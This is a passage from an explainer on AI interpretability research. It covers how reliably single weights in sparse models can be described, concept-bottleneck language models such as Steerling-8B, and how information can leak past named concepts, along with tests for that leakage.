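Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. For each nonzero weight they sampled, a language model wrote a short description of the text where that weight matters. Suppose removing the weight raises the network's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.02, that undoes 80% of the increase. If restoring it only in the rest of the text lowers the loss to 2.09, that undoes 10%.

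A description passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. These are the shares of nonzero weights whose descriptions reliably passed on new text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
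| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes weights easier to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights, but found none for 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Sending the computation through named concepts

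Developers train one layer of a concept bottleneck to match a list of labelled concepts, such as "small" or "round". Later layers can use only the scores for these concepts. If an object scores 0.3 for "small" and 0.9 for "round", a later layer might multiply them to get 0.27 for "small and round". Someone who thinks the object is small can change the 0.3 to 1 and see the result rise to 0.9.

People have to label examples of every concept, and the list of concepts may leave out one that the task needs. This is a serious limitation for language models, which have to deal with almost any subject.

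Steerling-8B, released in 2026, has unnamed concepts as well as named ones. According to Barbiero, whose diagram and code for it came up earlier, it was the largest publicly available language model built to be interpretable. After the attention and MLP layers, the model calculates the strength of every concept and keeps only the strongest ones in each group. Whatever the concepts don't account for stays in the stream as a remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible next word splits exactly into three parts:

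score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the three parts of a word's score are 4, 3 and 2, and the named concepts contribute the 4, removing all of them lowers the score from 9 to 5, and the model might still choose that word. In another model with the same diagram, the named concepts might contribute 8 of the 9, or almost nothing, because the shares depend on the learned weights. The diagram would be more useful if it showed each part's average share beside its line.

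The concepts also come after the ordinary transformer layers, so the diagram can show that a concept raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers detected that concept. This placement is probably a large part of why concept-based models have reached billions of weights while weight-sparse models have not.

Models that use named concepts may not have to be less capable. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues report in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) that concept-based language models built according to their theory performed as well as equivalent ordinary ones. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because a layer of concepts restricts a model much less than setting nearly all its weights to zero.

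### Information hidden behind a name

The main objection to named concepts is that a unit can match its label and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose "round" is 0.9 for apples and 0.8 for balls. Both values correctly indicate a round object, but a later layer could use the difference to tell apples from balls. A reader would think the model was using only roundness.

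One way to test for leakage is to replace the concept values with people's yes-or-no labels. If accuracy falls sharply, the later layers were probably using something that the labels don't contain. Another test uses Barbiero and colleagues' condition that the same concept values should always give the same output. If changing a photo's background changes the answer while all the concept values stay the same, information is reaching the output without passing through the concepts.

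Developers can penalise violations of this condition during training, which reduces them but doesn't rule them out. They can also build the condition into the architecture so that it holds for every input. Information then can't bypass the concepts, but it can still pass through differences in a concept's value, such as that between 0.9 and 0.8. Barbiero and colleagues also require a concept's value to rise whenever a person would say that the concept applies more strongly, but they don't specify by how much.

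Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between apples and balls, much as logic chips ignore small differences in voltage. It could also discard legitimately useful information. Some leakage could still remain, because a network might switch on "round" and "square" together to encode something else.

Gao and colleagues tried similar rounding on their sparse circuits, allowing each node only two values. Many circuits still worked, though the results were noisy. One node in the bracket circuit needed three values to distinguish text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list, so its symbol would have to be a three-position switch.
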